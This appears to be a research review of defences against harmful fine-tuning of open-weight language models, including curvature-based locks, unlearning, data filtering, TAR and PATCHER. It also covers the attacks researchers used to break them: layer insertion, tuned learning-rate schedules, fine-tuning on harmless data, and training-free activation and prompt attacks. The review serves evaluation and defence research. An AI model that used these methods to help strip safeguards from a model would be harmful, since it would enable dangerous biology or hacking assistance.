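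The practical method, BECON, trains the model so that one small step on harmful data reduces the error as little as possible. It also tries to raise the Hessian's condition number, using gradients from small batches of harmful examples in place of the Hessian to save compute. In the reported experiments, models resisted harmful fine-tuning better and kept most of their ordinary ability and trainability. The theory motivates the method but doesn't give a minimum number of updates needed to retrain the tested models.

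### What an informed attacker has to pay

Even a valid lower bound for ordinary fine-tuning would not cover attackers who change the model before training it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that such an attacker can undo the kind of protection SpecDef provides, and they give an upper limit on the resources needed.

They first show that the protection has to be in the weight matrices. They assume that inputs have a limited size and that the other parts of the network, such as the functions between layers, cannot amplify changes much. Under those conditions, a change that preserves the outputs can raise the curvature without limit only if it alters the weight matrices.

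The second step concerns a network with n layers whose largest singular value is M. An attacker can reduce that value to at most M^(1/k), without changing the network's outputs, by adding at most (k − 1)·n layers. If M is a million, doubling the number of layers brings it down to 1,000, and using six times as many layers as the original brings it down to 10. If the defender raises M to a trillion, the attacker needs only twelve times as many layers as the original to reach 10, so squaring M doubles the number of layers needed. The theorem is for simple feed-forward networks, and the paper extends it to transformers under further technical assumptions.

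The theorem limits the singular values but not the recovery time, so Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also tested whether training became fast again. They applied SpecDef to one layer of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B. Without SpecDef, the attack took 80 updates. With a multiplier of 100,000, it took 130 updates after the attacker added one layer to the model. It took 100 updates with a multiplier of a million and two added layers, and 30 with a multiplier of a billion and three added layers.

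Undoing the defence took more computing resources when it covered the whole model. With SpecDef applied to all layers of SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, an attacker had to make the model about four times larger to undo a multiplier of 100,000 and ten times larger to undo one of 10 million. For the 10 million multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. At that speed, 100 updates take 12.5 minutes, and many consumer graphics cards have enough memory.

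The burden would be heavier for a larger model. A model ten times the size of an 8-billion-parameter one has 80 billion parameters, which need 160 gigabytes at 16 bits each before training begins. This could deter someone with a single graphics card, though not a well-funded group. The attacker may not need a larger model against SpecDef itself. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not hide the layers it inserts, so somebody who recognises them could reverse the change.

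They conclude that the limit applies to any defence that works by making harmful training slow, which is broader than what they prove. A defender could in principle also trap training at a poor solution or start it far from any harmful one. They argue that such traps are rare, hard to construct and easy to escape with random noise, and that fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal. These are good reasons to expect little from either approach, but they are not part of the theorem.

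### Slowing only the harmful training

SpecDef also hinders legitimate users, because it blocks training on all data. An earlier version of the work, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, made this the aim and described a lock that prevents a model from learning any new task. The lock would stop a company from accidentally weakening a model's refusals while adapting it to answer customers' questions, but it would also prevent the adaptation, which is one of the main reasons to use an open-weight model.

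A more selective defence would raise the curvature only for harmful data. Suppose a model outputs a·b·x₁ + c·x₂, with a = 100, b = 0.01 and c = 1. Harmful examples have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while harmless ones have x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The highest stable learning rate is about 0.0002 for the harmful data and 2 for the harmless data. If the harmless examples instead have x₁ = 0.1, their limit falls to about 0.02. The defence therefore becomes less selective the more features harmful and harmless data share, as biology lessons and instructions for misusing biology do.

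In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues took up this approach in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. "Distribution-specific" means that the method controls curvature for one kind of data. A defender can derive a finite-sample guarantee from a limited number of examples, with a stated allowance for the chance that they were unrepresentative. Such a guarantee is useful because the defender never sees the attacker's training set. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues class the method with SpecDef as a function-preserving change to curvature, and say that the convergence guarantees of both hold "under specified attack assumptions".

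Such a guarantee holds only against a specified attack or a limited family of attacks, so it does not cover an attacker who breaks its assumptions. It may also fail to cover one who trains on a different kind of harmful text, since examples from one source are weak evidence about the curvature on another. The theorem about enlarged models also matters here, because its limit on the singular values of the weights holds whatever data the attacker uses. If a selective defence depends on making those values large, an attacker with enough memory can reduce them again.

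## Does removing dangerous knowledge give a guarantee?

Methods that slow retraining leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to make it hard to reach. A developer could instead try to make sure the model doesn't contain it. An attacker can undo refusal training with a few examples because the model still contains the knowledge needed to answer. If the model never learned it, the hope is that no edit could produce those answers except training the model on the subject.

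Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge in two ways. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability the model has acquired. Unlearning costs far less than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but it often hides the knowledge instead of removing it. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared learning rates, the model trained on filtered data lasted more than five times as long at the highest rate as the models treated with ELM or RMU, two unlearning methods.

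### Training without the dangerous documents

That filtered model came from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens, and varied only which documents they removed. They aimed to remove the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, the biology test used in that comparison. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for knowledge too dangerous to test openly.

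The filter used key terms that a language model listed from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest version removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep those it judged harmless. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

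On the full test, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the strictly filtered one 39.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. These scores partly reflect shortcuts, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on other abilities. For example, the model with the milder filter scored 44.7% on a broad test of general knowledge, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model.

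### Ten thousand updates

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms. The longest runs took about 10,000 updates and covered 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, whether the attack changed all the weights or only added low-rank corrections. Of ten earlier studies that tried to recover this kind of knowledge by fine-tuning, none ran more than 3,000 updates, and four stopped at 20 or fewer.

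The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains the model so that dangerous text no longer produces its usual internal activations, while activations for harmless text stay the same. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, but it withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, though the same training had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. The likely reason is that circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in place, so almost any further training can uncover it. A filtered model never had the specialist knowledge, and Wikipedia articles cannot supply it.

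The full attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 updates could also run thousands. They expect the data to be the harder part for an attacker, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. This argument is reasonable for amateurs, but it doesn't establish a minimum cost, and one attacker could share a dataset with others.

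The attack also put back less than 1% of the roughly 42 billion tokens that the strict filter took out of the main training phase, assuming the removed documents were of average length. Most of the removed text was probably ordinary biology. Still, an attacker with more text could train for much longer than 10,000 updates, and the experiment does not show what would happen then.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

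An attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of putting it back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

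One argument is that somebody who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing when one abstract contains the answer, but less so when the model can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds, because that saves the user much more work.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for refusal, so it could support a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge but not a claim that it will refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion weights that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

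Even the narrower claim is hard to test. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, expecting it to make the dangerous knowledge harder to recover, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False statements should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text helped the models exploit cues in the test questions. A higher score after further training is therefore weak evidence that a model has gained the knowledge.

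### Mutual information

To certify a filtered or unlearned model, a developer would need a quantity that shows the knowledge is gone, and a proof that recovery is then slow. A natural candidate is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities A and B, it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

The sum runs over every pair of values a and b, and p(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If A and B are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a)·p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information. Suppose instead that B is a fair coin toss and A is an accurate record of it. Heads and tails each have probability ½, the fraction in the brackets is ½ / (½ · ½) = 2 for both, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

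In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed that mutual information at release cannot by itself certify slow recovery. For filtering, they measured the information the weights contain about a harmful dataset, treated as a random sample. This information is zero if training never uses the sample or anything that depends on it. For unlearning, they measured the information the model's output or internal representation contains about the correct answer. If that is zero, no method of reading the output can predict the answer better than guessing from how common each answer is.

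Filtering training data gives only a narrow guarantee. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 papers at random from a field and leaves them out of training. The weights then contain no information about which papers the developer picked, but the model may still learn the same facts from the textbooks that remain.

### From no information to full recovery in one update

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove their result with a model that has a single weight, a. The input X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer Y equals X. The model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about Y.

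The attacker's error is ½(aX − X)². Because X² is always 1, this equals ½(a − 1)², and its slope is a − 1. At release the slope is −1. One update of gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore gives

a = 0 − 1 · (−1) = 1.

The model now outputs X. Its error has fallen from ½ to zero, and the mutual information between its output and the answer has risen from zero to the maximum of 1 bit.

The example also works for filtering if we add a second weight for some useful task and train it on harmless data, leaving a at its starting value of 0. Neither weight depends on the harmful dataset, so they contain no information about it. The attacker's single update changes only a and leaves the useful ability intact.

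A certificate based only on mutual information must give the same lower bound on recovery time for every model in which that information is zero. If these include the one-weight model, which recovers the answer in one update, the bound can't exceed one update, and every successful attack needs at least that many anyway. The two-weight model that outputs a·b·x, released with both weights at 0, also carries no information about the answer, but gradient descent never recovers it, so zero information doesn't determine how long recovery takes or whether it happens.

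Recovery is fast in the one-weight model because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. Pretraining can give a language model a similar head start. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained a very small language model to sort news stories into four categories, then used unlearning to remove its ability to tell world news from business news. Relearning this took 252 updates on average. A pretrained copy that they had never taught to sort the stories learned faster, in 75 updates, while a network with random weights had not succeeded after 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the untaught copy was also much worse at the other two categories.

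A large amount of remaining information doesn't determine the recovery time either. For example, a model whose output is a single number, starting at 0, could train on one harmful example, labelled 1 or −1 with equal probability, and ten harmless examples labelled 0, with a step size of 0.5. If the harmful example comes last, the output ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, each later update halves its effect, and the output ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The output's sign matches the label in both cases, so the mutual information between the output and the label is 1 bit. But an attacker who retrains on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 needs 12 updates to bring half the squared error down to 0.01 in the first case and 19 in the second.

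### A test on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tested the unfiltered and strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and kept the other 100 questions for testing. In some runs they first rescaled the queries and keys in a way that changes how the model trains but not what it outputs. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation over three runs.

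| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 ± 1.8% | 60.0 ± 2.2% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slowly | 61.5 ± 7.6% | 42.7 ± 5.4% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5 ± 5.0% | 45.3 ± 4.1% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to train fast | 69.3 ± 4.4% | 54.0 ± 5.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the whole difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. The slowed unfiltered model also took longer to reach 60% than the original filtered model. A gap in recovery time between two models may therefore come from how their weights are scaled, at least under plain gradient descent.

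The held-out scores are a better measure of the model's knowledge, because the attacker had shown the model the answers to the training questions. Rescaling closed 8.7 percentage points of the 14.7-point held-out gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. The remaining 6 points are hard to interpret because, with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 5 points. The three runs used the same held-out questions and differed only in the order of the training examples, so averaging them does little to reduce that error.

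The comparison also favoured the filtered model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled it to train faster, but they tested the unfiltered model only in its original form and in a slowed one. The unfiltered model might also have trained faster after a suitable rescaling. A robust certificate has to cover the fastest version an attacker can reach, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model.

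### How much the result says about filtering

The theorem, which rules out certificates that rely on mutual information alone, does not depend on this experiment. Its proof would still stand if filtered language models turned out to be very hard to retrain. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from the experiment, that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once the scaling of the weights is taken into account. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say filtering can still be useful.

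The evidence for the stronger conclusion is thin. All the runs used one learning rate, one training method and one budget, which was about 3% of the updates in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack. The attacks also differed in that O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text and then asked questions about the subject, while Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself. Their test set included the questions that models can answer from the options alone, so some of the improvement may come from learning patterns in how the test was written. The filtered model's held-out score without rescaling was 45.3%, no better than the 46% from always choosing the longest answer.

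A better experiment would repeat the long attack on scientific text, but rescale each model and tune the learning rate to make it train as fast as possible. It would then score the models on the 868 questions without known shortcuts. If the filtered model still lagged well behind, scaling could not explain the difference.

The 10,000 updates are not a guaranteed minimum either. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues brought a filtered model to 60% on the biology test in only 126 updates, using a learning rate 1.5 times that of the long attack. Shortcuts may also explain part of that result. But O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks could extract more from their models than their own did. The long attack is good evidence that a filtered model takes a long time to learn a subject from papers, but it doesn't show how quickly a better-designed attack could succeed.

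### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed dangerous material from the training of a much larger model before releasing it openly. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes this model, K3.1 Pro, as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, the company found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for completing tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

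Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

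The test may also be small. The scores of 90.5%, 81% and 33.3%, and the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for a DeepSeek model, match 19, 17, 7 and 18 successes out of 21. If the test has 21 tasks, the model succeeded on two fewer after the cuts, a difference that could easily be chance.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than specialist biology because it draws heavily on ordinary programming. Much of the knowledge needed to exploit a memory bug is knowledge of how programs manage memory, and removing all of it would make a model poor at coding. The four scores also measure the models as trained, so they don't show how quickly an attacker could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning a released model.

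Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. Maier reports that the company did not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated computer networks and reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three of them. No open-weight model had done so before. That result fits Moonshot's claim about the limits of hacking ability, but Anthropic can monitor and restrict the use of Mythos 5, while anyone can run K3.1 Pro with its safeguards removed.

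## Why do fine-tuning defences pass their tests and later fail?

Most defences against fine-tuning come with test results rather than a proof. Other researchers have since broken many of the defended models, often with attacks that barely differ from the ones in the original tests.

The attacker has an advantage because they act after the defender has committed to a release. They choose the training data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate and the number of updates, and can retry with other settings if a run fails. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a defence has to hold at larger training budgets than its designers used to build and test it.

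### Rehearsing the attack in training

In 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance), which prepares a model by simulating attacks during training. Its main purpose is to stop attackers from restoring knowledge that could help someone make weapons or hack computers. It works as follows:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method.
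2. The developer fine-tunes copies of the model for 64 updates each, as an attacker might.
3. The developer calculates which change to the weights would make the attacked copies less certain about dangerous text.
4. The developer applies that change to the original model, along with another that preserves its predictions and internal activations on ordinary text.
5. The developer discards the copies and repeats steps 2 to 4, for 750 rounds in all.

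If w stands for the model's weights and A(w) for the weights after a simulated attack, training tries to minimise

λ · (average of R(A(w)) over the simulated attacks) + U(w).

R is high when an attacked copy predicts dangerous text confidently, U is high when the original model has lost ordinary ability, and λ sets the balance between them. In step 4, TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, because tracing exactly how each original weight affects the result of all 64 updates may not be feasible.

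The choice of R affected how well the defence worked. When the researchers trained the model to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the error jumped in the first few updates of a simulated attack but was low later. They got better results by training the attacked copies to spread their predictions over many possible words. Eventually, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish.

Without a defence, Llama-3-8B answered 70.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The unlearning method RMU reduced this to 31.2%, but accuracy rose to an average of 64.9% after fine-tuning attacks. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after them. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of about 11 percentage points across three versions of the model. A separate version of TAR, which protected refusals instead of removing knowledge, worked much less well. Attacks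 on it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the released TAR model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They also tested a model protected by RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise. They mostly used attacks that the designers claimed their defences could withstand, and changed small details.

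The original RepNoise test always used the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. Qi and colleagues also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. In the originally reported results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the new tests, the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%.

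The originally reported scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the first testers had probably run too few attacks. If one run in five breaks a defence, a tester who runs the attack once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold, but an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success and can keep the best model.

Averaging over different attacks hides the same problem. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 updates and gave an average over 28 attacks. (A revised version claims resistance to hundreds of updates and up to 26 attacks.) Only two of the 28 attacks used low-rank adaptation, which largely broke the defence. Those two made up about 7% of the average, but an attacker could choose either one.

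Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients were extremely large in the first few updates, and the attacker's error rose sharply. With a learning-rate schedule that kept the early updates small, the error fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR's designers had chosen R partly to avoid a defence that worked only at the start of an attack, but the released model still seemed to depend on that kind of defence.

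The dangerous knowledge also seemed to remain in the model. Fine-tuning TAR on text that its developers had chosen as harmless restored much of its accuracy on the biology test. Fine-tuning RepNoise on only 100 harmless examples brought back much of its harmful behaviour. An earlier TAR release scored about 25% on the biology test, the level of guessing, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. The later release did not have this weakness, but it responded badly to harmless biology questions.

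### Four kinds of imagined attacker

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences by what their training objectives assume about the attacker. They found four templates.

| Template | What the developer trains for | Attacker it prepares for | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behaviour survives small changes to the weights or activations | One who makes only changes below a size limit | Vaccine, VAA |
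| Information removal | Activations on harmful text contain nothing useful | One who relies on the activations present at release | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | The model is safe, or useless, after a simulated attack | One whose attack resembles the simulation | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | Learning harmful answers damages ordinary ability | One whose training keeps triggering that damage | SEAM, SDD |

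The robust-basin objective has the form

max L(w + δ) + λ · C(w), with the maximum taken over every δ in a set Δ.

L is the model's error on both refusals and ordinary tasks, C is its error on ordinary tasks alone, and δ is a change to the weights or, in some of these defences, to the activations. Δ is the set of changes that the objective covers. If Δ contains only changes shorter than 0.1, the objective does not cover a change of length 0.2. Training does not prove that the model is robust even to the changes in Δ, because the developer can only estimate which one is the worst.

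Look-ahead training is similarly limited by the number of updates it simulates. Booster simulates one harmful update and TAR simulates 64, while the attacker can run thousands. SEAM, a coupling trap, trains the slopes for harmful and harmless data to point in opposite directions, so that reducing the error on harmful data raises the error on harmless data. This holds near the released weights, but the slopes change as the weights move and may stop opposing each other.

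The classification gives a reason to expect a defence to fail but does not prove that it will. A model trained to withstand 64 updates might happen to withstand 5,000, so researchers have to test how far the protection extends.

### Three passes through the harmful data

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences, covering every template except information removal, on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The attacker used low-rank adaptation to train each model on 9,000 harmful examples in three passes (3,375 updates). The researchers tested each combination of defence and model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they used a StrongREJECT grader to score harmfulness from 0 to 1 on 1,000 prompts, and measured capability with 600 general questions.

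In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 would hardly matter in practice, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

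Results on the other models varied more. The table shows some runs at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness, start to end | Capability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| Qwen3-8B, VAA | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| Zephyr-7B, VAA | never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

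VAA held on Zephyr at all three learning rates. But the defended model scored only 0.425 on capability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, so every legitimate user would get a less capable model. On Qwen3, the VAA-defended model's capability fell to roughly the level of guessing during the attack, which makes the final model almost useless to an attacker, but the attacker could have stopped earlier, when harmfulness was at its peak. CTRAP is meant to destroy a model's abilities when it is attacked, but Zephyr lost only a modest part of its ability while becoming very harmful.

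Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to continued training that goes beyond the region or attack length the defence covers. Their curves suggest that many of the defences hardly delayed the attack. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model.

Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same harmful dataset. More seeds or datasets could only reveal stronger attacks, so this does little to weaken the evidence that the defences fail. The evidence for VAA on Zephyr is less secure, because a different seed or a longer run might have broken that defence. The researchers also built the defended models themselves, and the defences' original designers might have got better results.

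### Attackers who tune their settings

*TAMPERBENCH* gave the attacker more freedom. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, against nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal activations while it ran. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its abilities beyond a set limit.

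Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack averaged 0.84, but fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker gained little from a more elaborate method. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. One attack brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

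TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B by 0.12. Even before any attack, it also reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of general ability, from about 0.45 to 0.18. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. The limit on lost ability was relative to each model's own score before the attack, so the TAR model needed to score only about 0.16 after an attack to count as useful. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the model being less capable overall.

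Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. On the two chat models, four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others made the Llama models much less capable, and attacks still made those models harmful.

### Attacks that need no training

An attacker may be able to stop a model from refusing without training it, in which case a defence that destroys the model during harmful training does nothing. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested two kinds of attack on three open-weight models, one of which had a self-destruction defence. One kind manipulated the prompt and the start of the reply, and the other removed the refusal signal from the model's internal activations. Both substantially increased the share of harmful answers.

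In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report that training-free attacks on Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate on one set of harmful prompts from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 28% with TAR. The same attacks reached 86% on the ordinary model, so TAR gave some protection. A prompt counted as a success if any of up to 96 settings worked, so these figures may overstate the success rate of a single attempt. Additional training against such attacks lowered their success rates by 10% to 20%.

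### What the defences can achieve

Many of these defences were designed for weaker attackers than the ones in the later tests, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a weak attack, with at most 64 updates and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings, it reduced the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A version of TAR reduced the harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Such protection could help a company whose training data happens to contain some harmful text. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or more.

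Newer methods try to prepare for longer attacks. TAR simulates a new attack for every round of training, which takes a lot of computation if the attack is long. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 updates and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 updates, it trains the weights w so that the model responds safely to harmful requests both at w and at w + δ. It runs 15 of these cycles, with a new simulated attack in each. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the two stages ran in parallel.

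The main test used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attacker changed all the model's weights over 2,000 updates, using 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate on one set of prompts.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
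| A second collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER withstood a much longer attack than the ones it simulated, a kind of generalisation that the four templates do not guarantee. But it gave little protection on this set of prompts when the harmful examples came from the third collection, and it weakened as the attacker used more examples. Protection was poor with 50 simulated updates and much better with 300, with diminishing gains after that. Neither Zloczower and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested PATCHER, so its resistance to their stronger attacks is unknown.

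The PATCHER paper also gives a mathematical reason to simulate longer attacks. The defender wants each training update to make the model safer after the real attack, but can only estimate the right direction from a simulated one. Suppose the real attack takes T updates and the simulation takes S, where S is at most T. Under some assumptions about smoothness, the relative error in the defender's direction is at most

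(1 − a)^(−T) · (1 − b)^(−(T − S)) − 1.

Here a and b are small numbers that grow with the learning rate and the curvature. If the error is below 1, a small enough update is certain to help. With the invented values a = b = 0.0001 and S = 300, the bound on the error is 0.45 for an attack of 2,000 updates and 1.64 for one of 5,000. Raising S to 5,000 lowers the bound for the longer attack to 0.65. But if the attack and the simulation both take 10,000 updates, the bound is 1.72, so even simulating the full attack doesn't guarantee that a small enough update will help.

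The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation. It concerns the direction of each training update and does not bound how harmful the attacked model can become.

A defence that only delays an attacker still has some value, depending on how much the extra updates cost. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that defences reported to withstand thousands of updates or more last only several hundred when other researchers test them. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $136 for 10,000 updates. At that rate, 500 updates would cost about $7, and trying 40 settings at 500 updates each would cost about $270, or more for a larger model. This might discourage someone who is merely curious, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

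### What a good test reports

A test should plot how harmfulness and capability change as the attack continues, using what Zloczower and colleagues call cost curves. It should include the same curves for an undefended model to show how much delay the defence adds. Zloczower and colleagues also recommend doubling the length of the attack to see whether it succeeds more often, a check taken from earlier work on adversarial attacks. If harmfulness is still rising when the run ends, the run was too short to show the defence's limit.

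Reducing these curves to one number can be misleading. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at regular intervals and combine the results over the whole attack. They measure safety as the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong. TAR came last of eleven models because its average capability was 0.144, although its average safety was 0.917. Guessing among four answers would give a safety score of 0.75, so a score of 0.917 suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. Such failures are easier to notice when safety and capability are plotted separately.

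Testers should tune their attacks as thoroughly as a real attacker could. Qi and colleagues recommend using several random seeds and attacks designed for the particular defence. Testers should report the worst result as well as the average, and how many settings they tried. They should also investigate why an attack failed, since the early instability in TAR's training pointed directly to a better attack.

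Testers need to compare the capability of both the defended model and the attacked model with that of the original. The first comparison shows how much capability legitimate users lose, and the second shows how much the attacker gets. If testers compare the attacked model only with the defended one, as in *TAMPERBENCH*, a defence can look better because it damaged the model before release.

Finally, the tests should include different kinds of edit. Fine-tuning with harmful data, fine-tuning with harmless data, pruning, and changes to the prompt or internal activations can each give a different result for the same model. Designers who test only fine-tuning should limit their claim to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues compare this to how burglary-resistant safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other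 tools or longer attacks.

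## What assurance is possible once the weights are public?

Independent testers have broken many of the defences meant to keep a model safe under fine-tuning, so developers who plan to publish weights can start by assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards. They then have to ask how much harm the model could help cause without them, and whether people can already get the same help elsewhere. Developers can gather evidence on both questions before release, but they cannot prove the answers.

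### Attacking the model before publishing it

Tests of a model in its released form can badly understate the danger. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After Wallace and colleagues trained it further, it scored above 20%, their estimate of expert performance.

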